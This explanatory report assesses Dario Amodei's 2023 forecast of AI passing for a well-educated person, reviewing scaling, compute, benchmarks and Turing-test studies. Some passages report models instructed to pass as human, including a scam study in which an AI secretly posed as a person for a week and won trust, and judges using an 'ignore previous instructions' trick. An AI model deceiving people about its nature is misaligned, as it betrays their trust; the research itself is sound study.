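# Dario Amodei's 2023 forecast that AI could pass for a well-educated person within two to three years

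## What did Amodei predict in August 2023?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, an American AI company he co-founded after leading research at OpenAI. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that can hold a conversation in text. In the summer of 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Amodei for two hours. *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* gives the full transcript. About 28 minutes in, Patel asked when AI would reach "something kind of human level". Amodei replied that a model that seems like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation "could happen in two or three years", provided nobody slowed progress down for safety's sake.

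That answer is narrower than "human-level AI", which is how some people retold it. It is also too vague to bet on.

### Scaling and training

Amodei's confidence came from scaling, which means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. A number called the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

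Amodei's examples show why predicting the next word isn't trivial. A model needs some arithmetic to continue "two plus two equals". In another example, Mary leaves an object in a room and Chuck removes it while she isn't looking. To continue that story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what Mary believes, an ability psychologists test in children.

The loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power, data and model size grow, a measured regularity that researchers call the scaling laws. The loss L falls with computing power C roughly as L ≈ aC^(−b), where a and b are constants fitted to measurements. This formula ignores a minimum loss that no model can go below. Because b is small, each further improvement of the same size takes far more computing power than the last. Amodei told Patel that the loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that nobody had a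 satisfying explanation of why. He guessed that language has a few common patterns, such as nouns following verbs, and a long tail of subtle ones, and that each tenfold increase in scale lets a model capture a bit more of the tail.

The smooth loss curve can't be used to predict when a model will gain a particular ability. Amodei compared the loss to average weather, which forecasters can predict, and a specific ability to the weather on one day. When a model learns to add, its chance of giving the right answer may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand while it still looks incapable, and then the ability seems to appear suddenly. Talking like an educated person is also a specific ability, so nobody could have read the date of his forecast off a scaling curve. The date was a judgement by someone who had watched many of these curves.

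The other main method of training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. In 2020 Amodei had suspected that RL might be a better use of resources than more pretraining, and he was surprised by how much pretraining continued to improve models. In 2023 he still expected that models would need RL to carry out long tasks. By February 2026, when Patel interviewed him again in *Dario Amodei*, developers were running a large RL phase on top of pretraining, and Amodei said its gains followed the same sort of regular curve.

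### The models he was looking at

Claude 2 was about a month old when Amodei was asked what salary it would deserve as an Anthropic employee. He said it felt like "an intern in most areas", but that in a few areas the models were savants and might be better than anyone at the company. He thought they might already be superhuman at constrained writing, such as filling a page without using the letter E. They were only beginning to prove relatively simple theorems. They made "really dumb mistakes", were poor at correcting them, and lost track during long tasks.

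He also pointed out that chatbots were built to answer one or a few questions and had no life experience to talk about, which is a handicap in an hour-long conversation.

Amodei had been surprised that models entered the range of human ability at different times for different tasks, and that the range was so wide. He had once pictured intelligence as a single scale on which models would pass the least and the most gifted humans in quick succession.

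### The forecast, clause by clause

Amodei began his answer to Patel with "It depends on the thresholds", in effect declining to date "human level" as such. A few minutes earlier he had listed several levels that people might care about, among them AI taking over research and AI matching the average person's economic output, and had said he suspected they would all arrive "within a few years". In this answer he put a date on one level, which this report calls the educated-person threshold.

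In Amodei's conversational test, the model has to come across as "basically like a generally well educated human", "even if you talk to it for an hour or so". An hour gives a person time to notice a lost thread or a silly mistake that they would miss in five minutes. Amodei did not say who does the talking, whether they type or speak, or whether they are trying to catch the model out, though a friendly hour with a curious stranger is a very different test from a hostile hour with an AI researcher. "Generally well educated" puts the bar well below a specialist, presumably around a graduate with broad knowledge.

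The date is the clearest part. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023) came out on 8 August 2023, and two to three years later gives a forecast window of August 2025 to August 2026. (The two men had recorded the conversation a little earlier, which makes no difference worth arguing about.)

At the end of his answer, Amodei restated the forecast. This time he described a model that "kind of sounds like a reasonably generally educated human across the board", and said this "could be quite close". The scope of "across the board" is unclear. "Sounds like" limits the test to conversation, but he introduced the remark as a point about "base technical capability", which suggests the underlying abilities. He had also just explained that models reach the human range in different areas at different times, so a claim about all areas is much stronger than a claim about the typical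 conversation.

Between the first statement of the forecast and this restatement, Amodei named three thresholds that this level might not reach:

- the point where models become existentially dangerous, meaning able to threaten humanity's survival ("I suspect it's not quite there yet");
- the point where models can take over most AI research;
- the point where models seriously change how the economy works.

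He said that AI might converse like an educated person without them, and that they might follow "at various times after that". He did not rule out any of them for the period.

Patel found it odd that a model could pass for an educated person but not replace one at work. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that an educated person's level of skill isn't high enough. To speed up AI research, he said, a model must add something to the work of the thousand or so experts who are best at it, and being better than the average person at every task doesn't achieve that. He called this comparative advantage, rather loosely, since economists use the term to explain why even a weaker worker has something useful to do.

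The other reason was friction in adopting the models. A chatbot may in principle do everything a customer service department does, but a company still has to fit it into the way its people work, and turning a demonstration into a system that 100,000 people use takes much more work. Amodei thought many customers in 2023 were getting much less out of the models than they could, because working out how to use them takes time.

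### Three readings

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can help test at least three versions of Amodei's prediction, and a model could satisfy one but fail another.

Reading A is that a judge cannot tell the model from a person. This is the standard of the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a human and a machine and must say which is which. The term "Turing Test" came from Patel's follow-up question. Amodei answered without objecting to the description, which is some evidence that he accepted it, though people often don't correct an interviewer's descriptions.

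Reading B is that the model converses as well as an educated person, meaning that it is as well informed, as coherent and as quick to understand a point, even if nobody mistakes it for a human. A model that says at the start that it is an AI fails under reading A but can still do well under B. A model might also pass under A by fooling a judge with typing errors and small talk, but fail under B because it said nothing an educated person would find worth hearing.

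Reading C is that the model matches an educated person in every mental ability, including memory, reasoning and learning. The restated forecast supports this reading, as does Amodei's remark about something "better than the average human at every task", which he made while explaining why such a model might still not matter much for research.

Reading B fits his main sentence best. He said that the model would be "like" an educated human to someone who talks to it. A model could meet that description without being indistinguishable from a human or having every ability an educated human has. But A and C also have support in the transcript, so a fair assessment has to test all three.

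### How firm is "could happen"?

If AI had not reached the threshold by August 2026, Amodei could have said, correctly, that he had only called it possible. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, ran into the same problem with the word "could" in a later Anthropic forecast. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) There, "we expect" suggested a probability above 50%, while "could" suggested a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. An event with a 25% chance fails to happen three times out of four, so a single hit or miss would be weak evidence of the forecaster's accuracy.

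However, the rest of Amodei's answer is firmer than the verb. He said a slowdown for safety would be "the main reason it wouldn't happen", and that judging only by the logistics and economics of scaling, the threshold was not far off at all. Earlier in the interview, he said he would not bet on data or computing power running out. Someone who thought the odds were one in four would have more obstacles to name. His answer suggests he thought the odds were above 50% if nobody slowed down, but this is an inference, since he gave no number.

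He did give a number about fourteen minutes later. "I wouldn't say it's 100%," he told Patel. "It could be 50-50." By then they were discussing misuse, specifically whether OpenAI had been too worried when it held back an earlier model, GPT-2, and whether Anthropic's warnings about biological weapons, which also covered two or three years, were more credible. It is unclear whether the 50-50 applies to both the weapons warnings and the educated-person forecast. Amodei introduced the figure with "in all these statements I've said", which might include the forecast, but he next spoke of "a substantial risk" that "we don't want to take", which fits weapons much better. He was reluctant to give odds, and said later in the interview that he was "not super into" questions about his probability distributions.

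### "Human-level AI" and "powerful AI"

Later accounts dropped or weakened some of Amodei's hedges. Marketing AI Institute's *Brace Yourself* reported in its headline that an AI expert "Forecasts Human-Level AI in Just 2-3 Years", and its text refers to general human-level intelligence. It includes Amodei's warning that such a system would not rapidly replace workers, but omits the hour-long conversation and "it depends on the thresholds", so he appears to answer the question he had declined. Patel also remembered the forecast slightly differently in the February 2026 interview, where he told Amodei that it had been right. He recalled it as "we should expect" systems that are "hard to tell" apart from a well-educated human, which changed "could" to "should expect" and replaced "like" with reading A.

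The 2023 forecast can also be confused with Amodei's later forecasts about what he calls "powerful AI". *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats the definition from his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. On this definition, powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and carries out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. Millions of copies run at once, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A model could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation without having any of these properties.

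The 2023 forecast is easy to confuse with later forecasts of powerful AI because their dates overlap. *Machines of Loving Grace* put the arrival of powerful AI "as early as 2026". In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research put the chance of that at about 6%.

Amodei's forecast is open to a complaint that Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* made against the whole industry early in 2025. A date a few years out is "close enough to be tantalizing" but far enough away that people will have forgotten the promise when it falls due, so the forecaster can make it again. Axios did not mention the 2023 interview, but it did quote Amodei saying in January 2025 that models would gradually become better than people at almost everything over "the next two or three years", the same time frame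 he had given in 2023.

The reply is that these are different thresholds, since an hour of educated conversation is a much lower bar than being better than people at almost everything, and Amodei had said in 2023 that the higher bars might come later. This works as a defence of the 2023 forecast, but less well for powerful AI, where the threshold has stayed the same and the date has moved. In the original essay, Amodei allowed for 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, and the next month he told Patel that he had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", of one to three years. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei 2026), published in June, calls it likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer", which means the middle of 2027 at the earliest. The earliest date has slipped by about a year in twenty months. That is within the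 margin Amodei gave when he said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two, but it is the pattern that Axios described.

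## Did the conditions he set hold?

Amodei set one explicit condition for the forecast, that neither individual companies, the industry as a whole, nor governments slowed progress for safety. Earlier in the interview, he also described the technical ways scaling could fail. These were unstated conditions, because the forecast relied on scaling and would probably have failed if scaling had stopped in 2024.

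### How scaling could have failed

Patel asked Amodei what he would blame if progress stalled short of human level. Amodei first named two practical obstacles, though he considered neither likely. Developers could run out of data, or they could use up the available computing power before the models were good enough. He admitted that on a naive count the industry was not far from running out of data, but he thought there were many other sources and that developers could also generate data themselves.

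Amodei thought it "very unlikely" that the scaling laws would stop holding. If they did, one possible cause was the network's design, or architecture. Modern language models are transformers, which can look back at distant parts of a text. Older designs are bad at this, and he expected them to improve at a different rate as they were scaled up. He said he would be very surprised if scaling stopped working for a reason unrelated to architecture.

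If a much bigger model released in 2024 was no better, and changing the architecture didn't help, Amodei would blame next-word prediction itself. Whether a computer program works can depend on a few rare tokens (words or pieces of words). Training reduces the average error over all tokens, so it might concentrate on the common ones and neglect the few that matter. Developers would then have to rely on reinforcement learning, which he expected to be slower because somebody has to design the reward. He didn't think this would happen either, and he gave no probability for any of these failures.

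### Did spending rise a hundredfold?

Patel guessed that the leading models of 2023 had cost about $100 million each, and Amodei accepted the order of magnitude. Amodei expected spending on the largest models to rise by "a factor of 100 or something", or to about $10 billion. He also expected chips and algorithms to improve. He gave no date for the increase in spending. Patel asked about $10 billion training runs in two to three years, and Amodei answered without disputing the figure.

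Outsiders can't check this directly because AI companies don't publish how much computing power they used to train their leading models, as Ritchie (2026) complains in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. Better figures are available for companies' total computing spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year, about ninety times the 2023 figure. But these totals also include the cost of running the models for customers.

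In the same analysis, OpenAI's spending grows threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. If the cost of the largest model had grown at those rates from $100 million in 2023, it would have reached $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion in 2025 and $2.7 billion to $6.4 billion in 2026. This crude extrapolation is too high if serving customers now takes a larger share of computing. A $10 billion model before the end of August 2026 therefore looks unlikely, and at Anthropic it would have used a full quarter's computing budget. Amodei never said the educated-person threshold required a hundredfold increase in cost, so this doesn't count against the forecast.

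Computing power can grow faster than spending because chips improve. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) takes its figure from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. At that rate, training compute would have grown about 28-fold in the two years after the interview and nearly 150-fold in three, but the index appeared before the forecast window opened, so it doesn't show whether the trend lasted. The world's total stock of AI computing power has grown more slowly, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022 according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, or about 36-fold over three years. The largest training runs can't keep growing faster than the supply of chips indefinitely, but developers did not run out of computing power before August 2026.

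### Did the models keep improving?

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 120 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
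| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, the day before the window opened. By then the best score was 24 points above GPT-4's, and it rose another 12 by June 2026. These scores do not appear to show progress stalling. Progress has continued since the window closed, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*.

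The best score rose by about 6 points a year until reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and by about 14 points a year afterwards. Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before they answer. An Epoch AI study from April 2026 found a similar acceleration in three of its four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

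If the slower pace had continued from August 2023, the best model at the end of the window would have scored about 145. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached that score in March 2025, before the window opened. So the forecast may not have depended on the acceleration, though the models being judged in 2026 would have been much weaker without it.

The loss followed a very different path. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining record back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI had tested the models on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

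*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%. Amodei had told Patel in 2023 that the loss curves were already starting to bend, and that the last small improvements might matter most, perhaps separating a physics paper by Einstein from one by another physicist.

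In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, halfway through the forecast window, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

For most of the period, OpenAI's pretraining improved only slowly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 scores 27 points above GPT-4.

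The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the slow stretch happened because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that it ended when OpenAI fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the cause was poor execution at one company rather than a flaw in the scaling laws or a decision to slow down for safety. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but it fits the speed of the recovery better than a fundamental limit does. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also shows that Anthropic's loss has fallen over time.

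There are reasons for caution about the OpenAI curve. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's set of test text is small, and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison. The test also uses code, so it is an indirect guide to conversation. Epoch AI's index does not show the sharp break of early 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, hypothesise that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

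### More RL than he expected

Amodei was wrong about how the progress would come. In 2023 he told Patel that he didn't expect RL for longer tasks to take much more computing power. He said his earlier belief in very large amounts of RL was a mistake that came from underestimating how much models learned in pretraining.

By February 2026 reinforcement learning (RL) had become the large second phase of training that Amodei described to Patel. Scores on mathematics contests rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the training time. He said Anthropic saw this pattern across a wide variety of tasks. Developers had started with narrow tasks such as contest problems, then moved on to code and many other kinds of work. They hoped the skills would generalise, as they had when pretraining moved from small collections of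 text to the whole internet.

Few published figures show how much computing power goes into RL. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, reported using about as much computing power for RL as for pretraining on Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is much more than the small addition Amodei had expected, and close to the even split he had imagined and then rejected. This is only one company's figure, so the industry average may be different.

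The timing of the gains also points to RL. In a later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company's scores on the index separately and found that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with the research, but nostalgebraist asks why the cause shouldn't be large-scale RL, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

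This evidence falls short of showing the failure Amodei had described, in which next-word prediction stops working and RL has to replace it. Developers still put RL on top of a pretrained model, and OpenAI's pretraining gains returned once it trained better base models. A milder reading is that, for a couple of years, an extra dollar was better spent on RL than on pretraining.

Amodei told Patel in 2026 that he still held the hypothesis he had written down in 2017. In it he listed computing power, data and a training objective that can scale, and he allowed for reinforcement learning (RL) as well as next-word prediction. That is a fair description of his general theory, but the theory is hard to refute because success by either method would count in its favour. He also expected, more specifically, that RL would be cheap, and that turned out to be wrong.

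### Did anyone slow down for safety?

Amodei told Patel in 2023 that growing danger might lead companies or governments to scale more slowly than they could. He said Anthropic would support this, so he was not hoping that his safety condition would hold.

Governments passed AI laws, but these did not limit the size of training runs. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Complying takes work and may delay a release, but a developer that complies can keep training larger models.

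Companies did hold some models back. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the general public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Selected organisations got access so they could fix their systems first. This safety restriction fell within the forecast window, but it applied to a model Anthropic had already trained. Amodei's forecast was about when a capable enough model would exist, so limiting who could use one didn't delay the outcome he predicted. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing stronger models to the public that spring and summer.

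The clearest case of a company stopping a release over safety came just too late to affect the forecast's outcome. Reuters reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The delay was short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

A coordinated slowdown was still only a proposal at the end of 2026. Amodei published the essay *We must pace the frontier* in September, and in November Pachocki proposed using the loss to set shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes it, each company would commit not to cross a given limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan supports shared measures, but he points out that the loss leaves out everything a model learns from RL, which is a serious gap because much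 of the progress since 2024 came from RL. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies had already agreed under the White House Accords to establish safety standards, but he still hoped the field would agree on common limits.

Testing or caution may have delayed individual companies by some weeks, but there was no slowdown of the kind Amodei had named as the main threat to his forecast. Scaling also continued, though with more RL and less steady pretraining than he expected. The forecast can therefore be scored as if its conditions were met. If the models of August 2026 fell short of an educated person, neither a safety pause nor a failure of scaling explains the shortfall.

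## Can a model pass for an educated person in an hour's conversation?

Nobody appears to have run Amodei's hour-long test. The closest published experiment gave people 15 minutes and tested reading A, that a judge cannot tell the model from a person. Its newest model was released the day before the forecast window opened.

### The three-party test

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) followed the design that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge used a split screen to exchange text messages with a human and a machine at the same time. Both tried to persuade the judge that they were the human. After five minutes, the judge had to decide which one was human and give a reason. The participants were 126 students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They took turns as judge and human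 partner, producing 1,023 usable games. The first results appeared as a preprint in March 2025.

The models took the Turing test with two kinds of prompt. The minimal prompt contained an instruction to convince the judge that the model was human, along with some recent news and details of the study. The persona prompt added a character, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. With the persona, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without it, the rates were 36% and 38%.

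The score to beat is 50%, because judges choose between one human and one machine, and a judge who can't tell them apart will pick the machine as the human half the time. This test is stricter than showing judges one partner at a time, where a trusting judge can call everybody human and give the machine a high score. Judges who weren't paying attention would also produce 50%, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges picked ELIZA only 23% of the time, so most of them were paying attention.

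GPT-4.5's 73% is odd because it means judges could tell the two partners apart to some extent, but tended to mistake the machine for the human. Jones and Bergen explain that a judge compares each partner with an idea of how humans behave, and a machine can fit that idea better than a real person does. They add that the humans might have done equally well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

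Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants from Prolific and a fixed time of 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games, LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5's score is only marginally above chance, but reading A requires only that it not be below chance. GPT-5 therefore passed the closest thing to a direct test of Amodei's forecast.

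The table shows how often judges picked each machine as the human.

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Online, 5 min | Online, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

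Only online participants played the long games. Among them, LLaMa's score dropped from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, and ELIZA's dropped from 27% to 17%. LLaMa's overall score in the short games was also 56%, but that figure includes students. With so few games, chance could explain either drop on its own, but both are what one would expect if extra time helps the judge.

### Passing by seeming less educated

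Judges mostly made small talk. They asked about the partner's day or job in 61% of games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their stated reasons were most often about style, such as a typing error, or how the conversation flowed. Dolan (2026) writes in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that judges tended to see typos, gaps in knowledge and an informal tone as human.

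Judges who identified a partner as human because it didn't know something "any AI should know" were right more often than judges who gave most other reasons. A model therefore has to hide much of what it knows to pass. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making the kinds of mistakes a human would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He also suggests that models are better at appearing human than at working out how to do so, which would explain why the minimal prompt wasn't enough.

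The Turing test is an awkward measure of the educated-person threshold because the winning persona was a slangy teenager. A model that answers in tidy paragraphs and knows the history of the Hanseatic League will fail reading A because of those traits, but they count in its favour under reading B, that it converses as well as an educated person. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, which can't hold an educated conversation. Some judges took ELIZA for the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

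Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style can't fully explain a machine's success, since to score 50% it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. That is a fair point about conversations lasting a few minutes. In the student games, GPT-4.5 beat university students even though they could quiz each other about campus lunch spots. But few judges asked anything that would distinguish an educated person from an uneducated one, so the result is little evidence of whether a model can pass for an educated person.

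Software is also better than people at telling the model from the human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic judges on 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games, asking which partner was human. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right 89% of the time from the partners' words alone. The human judges had been right in 55% of the same games, and in only 40% of those with a persona. Amodei's forecast was about how a model seems to the person talking to it, so a detector's success doesn't count against the forecast.

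### The missing hour

Even the 15-minute games involved far fewer words than an hour's conversation. The judge split the time between two partners, and the interface capped each message at 300 characters, or about 50 words. A typical conversation had 22 messages, so it can't have been much longer than 1,100 words. Two people talking aloud for an hour say roughly 9,000. Other blind tests are even shorter. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people and 19 models took part in group chats that lasted three minutes.

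Some evidence suggests that longer conversations help judges. In the five-minute experiments, judges did better against LLaMa in longer games. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people compared real group discussions with ones written by older models, found that very short discussions were harder to tell apart than longer ones. But Hager and colleagues found no simple relation between length and accuracy, and the number of messages made no difference in the 15-minute games.

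The type of judge may matter more than the length of the conversation. The judges who were most often right typed nonsense or used known tricks, such as telling the partner to ignore its previous instructions. Few people thought of this in five minutes. Given an hour, a suspicious judge probably would, but a friendly one probably wouldn't. Jones and Bergen list tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, as future work.

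One study ran for longer than an hour in total, though its participants weren't looking for a machine. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of online scams, had 22 people text two partners, one human and one secretly an AI, for at least 15 minutes each per day for a week. The participants came to trust the AI more than the human. A few briefly had doubts, usually because the AI seemed to know so much. The models dated from early 2025 or before. The study is good evidence that a model can keep up a human character well past an hour with someone who has no reason to check, but weak evidence about how it would do with someone who has a reason.

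A much stricter test has been waiting since 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates by text, one computer and three humans, for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews for one trial. The computer has to do two things:

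- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- reach a median rank for humanness at least as high as that of two of the three humans.

A committee with a member from each side chooses the judges and writes detailed rules to prevent cheating. All candidates may invent a life story.

The bet was still open in December 2026, and nobody appears to have announced a result. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett (2020) asked in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* whether a computer would win it for Kurzweil, and in October 2025 forecasters put the chance at 85%. Metaculus' related question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a central estimate of May 2029. These forecasters evidently expected a model to pass the hard version well after Amodei's window closed. Passing Kurzweil's test in 2026 would have settled reading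 A, but failing it would not have refuted Amodei, because his forecast didn't require a panel of hostile judges.

### Speech

The machines clearly failed in spoken conversation. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded 28 people talking to nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In an online game, 397 listeners heard these recordings mixed with conversations between humans and judged whether the second speaker was a person. Across 2,968 judgments, no system passed. The best fooled listeners about 31% of the time, while listeners recognised humans as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

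The recordings mostly lasted 20 to 60 seconds, so the systems failed almost at once. Their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words, and they rarely hesitated or said "um". They also conveyed emotion weakly. The content of their speech was much better. Raters scored the systems close to humans for logical coherence and for remembering what had come earlier in the exchange, although less than a minute of talk barely tests memory.

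Speech is a harder case than Amodei specified, because a voice system has to do everything a text model does and also produce a convincing voice, which isn't part of being well educated. When he made the forecast, he was talking about models that people mostly typed to. On reading A, with "talk to it" taken literally, the systems of mid-2025 fell far short. Li and colleagues collected their judgments by the middle of September 2025, so their test doesn't cover voice systems from the rest of the window. Listeners who knew AI well were right 79% of the time, against 64% for those who knew it least. If that gap comes from experience, the spoken test will get harder as people get used to these voices.

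### Do the answers hold up?

For reading B, the risk in a long conversation is that the model loses track of the discussion or sticks to an early mistake, as 2023 models did on long tasks. A 2025 model can fit an hour's conversation in its context window, so it doesn't need to drop the beginning, but using all of that text well is harder than fitting it in.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks, both with full instructions in a single message and with a simulated user revealing the instructions bit by bit. Performance averaged 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces. The models' best attempts got somewhat worse, but most of the drop came from lower reliability, meaning a wider gap between a model's best and worst attempts at the same task. The models guessed at missing details, offered a complete answer too early, and then kept building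 on it after new information showed it was wrong.

*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) describes experiments by Chroma Research in which models gave poorer answers when their input included material unrelated to the question. A relaxed hour of conversation usually includes a lot of such material.

These results count against reading B, but less than the 39% figure suggests. They compare a model with the same model given better instructions, so they don't show that an educated person would have done better given the instructions in pieces. The tasks also had definite requirements, whereas much of an hour's conversation is opinions, explanations and stories, where a wrong early guess does little harm and the other person can correct it. The 15 models all date from May 2025 or earlier, before the forecast's window opened, and there seem to be no comparable figures for the models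 of 2026. Researchers were still studying the problem that year. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) cites several 2026 papers on why models get lost and how to prevent it, including one that uses reinforcement learning to train models for such conversations.

Someone who spent an hour asking a mid-2026 model about history, science or books would very probably have found it at least as well informed as an educated person, and quick to see the point of a question. The model was more likely to disappoint someone who spent the hour working through a complicated problem of their own and mentioned the decisive fact after forty minutes.

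## Do the models match an educated person across the board?

Reading C, under which a model matches an educated person in every mental ability, includes many abilities that would never come up in an hour of conversation. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure something very close to it. The paper defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. Amodei had compared AI with almost the same kind of person two years earlier.

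### The AGI score

The definition is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Most modern intelligence tests follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues turned its broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, and tested models with the kinds of tasks psychologists give people. They published scores for GPT-4, the strongest model when Amodei made his forecast, and for GPT-5.

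| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The AGI score is a plain sum. For GPT-5 it is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57.

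Neither model scored any points for storing long-term memories. The tasks include summarising the end of a novel draft the user shared yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. An hour's conversation barely tests this ability, because it all fits in the model's context window, the text it can take in at once. GPT-5 also got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, or made-up facts stated with confidence. This failure matters more for Amodei's test. One sample task is to describe Napoleon's key strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

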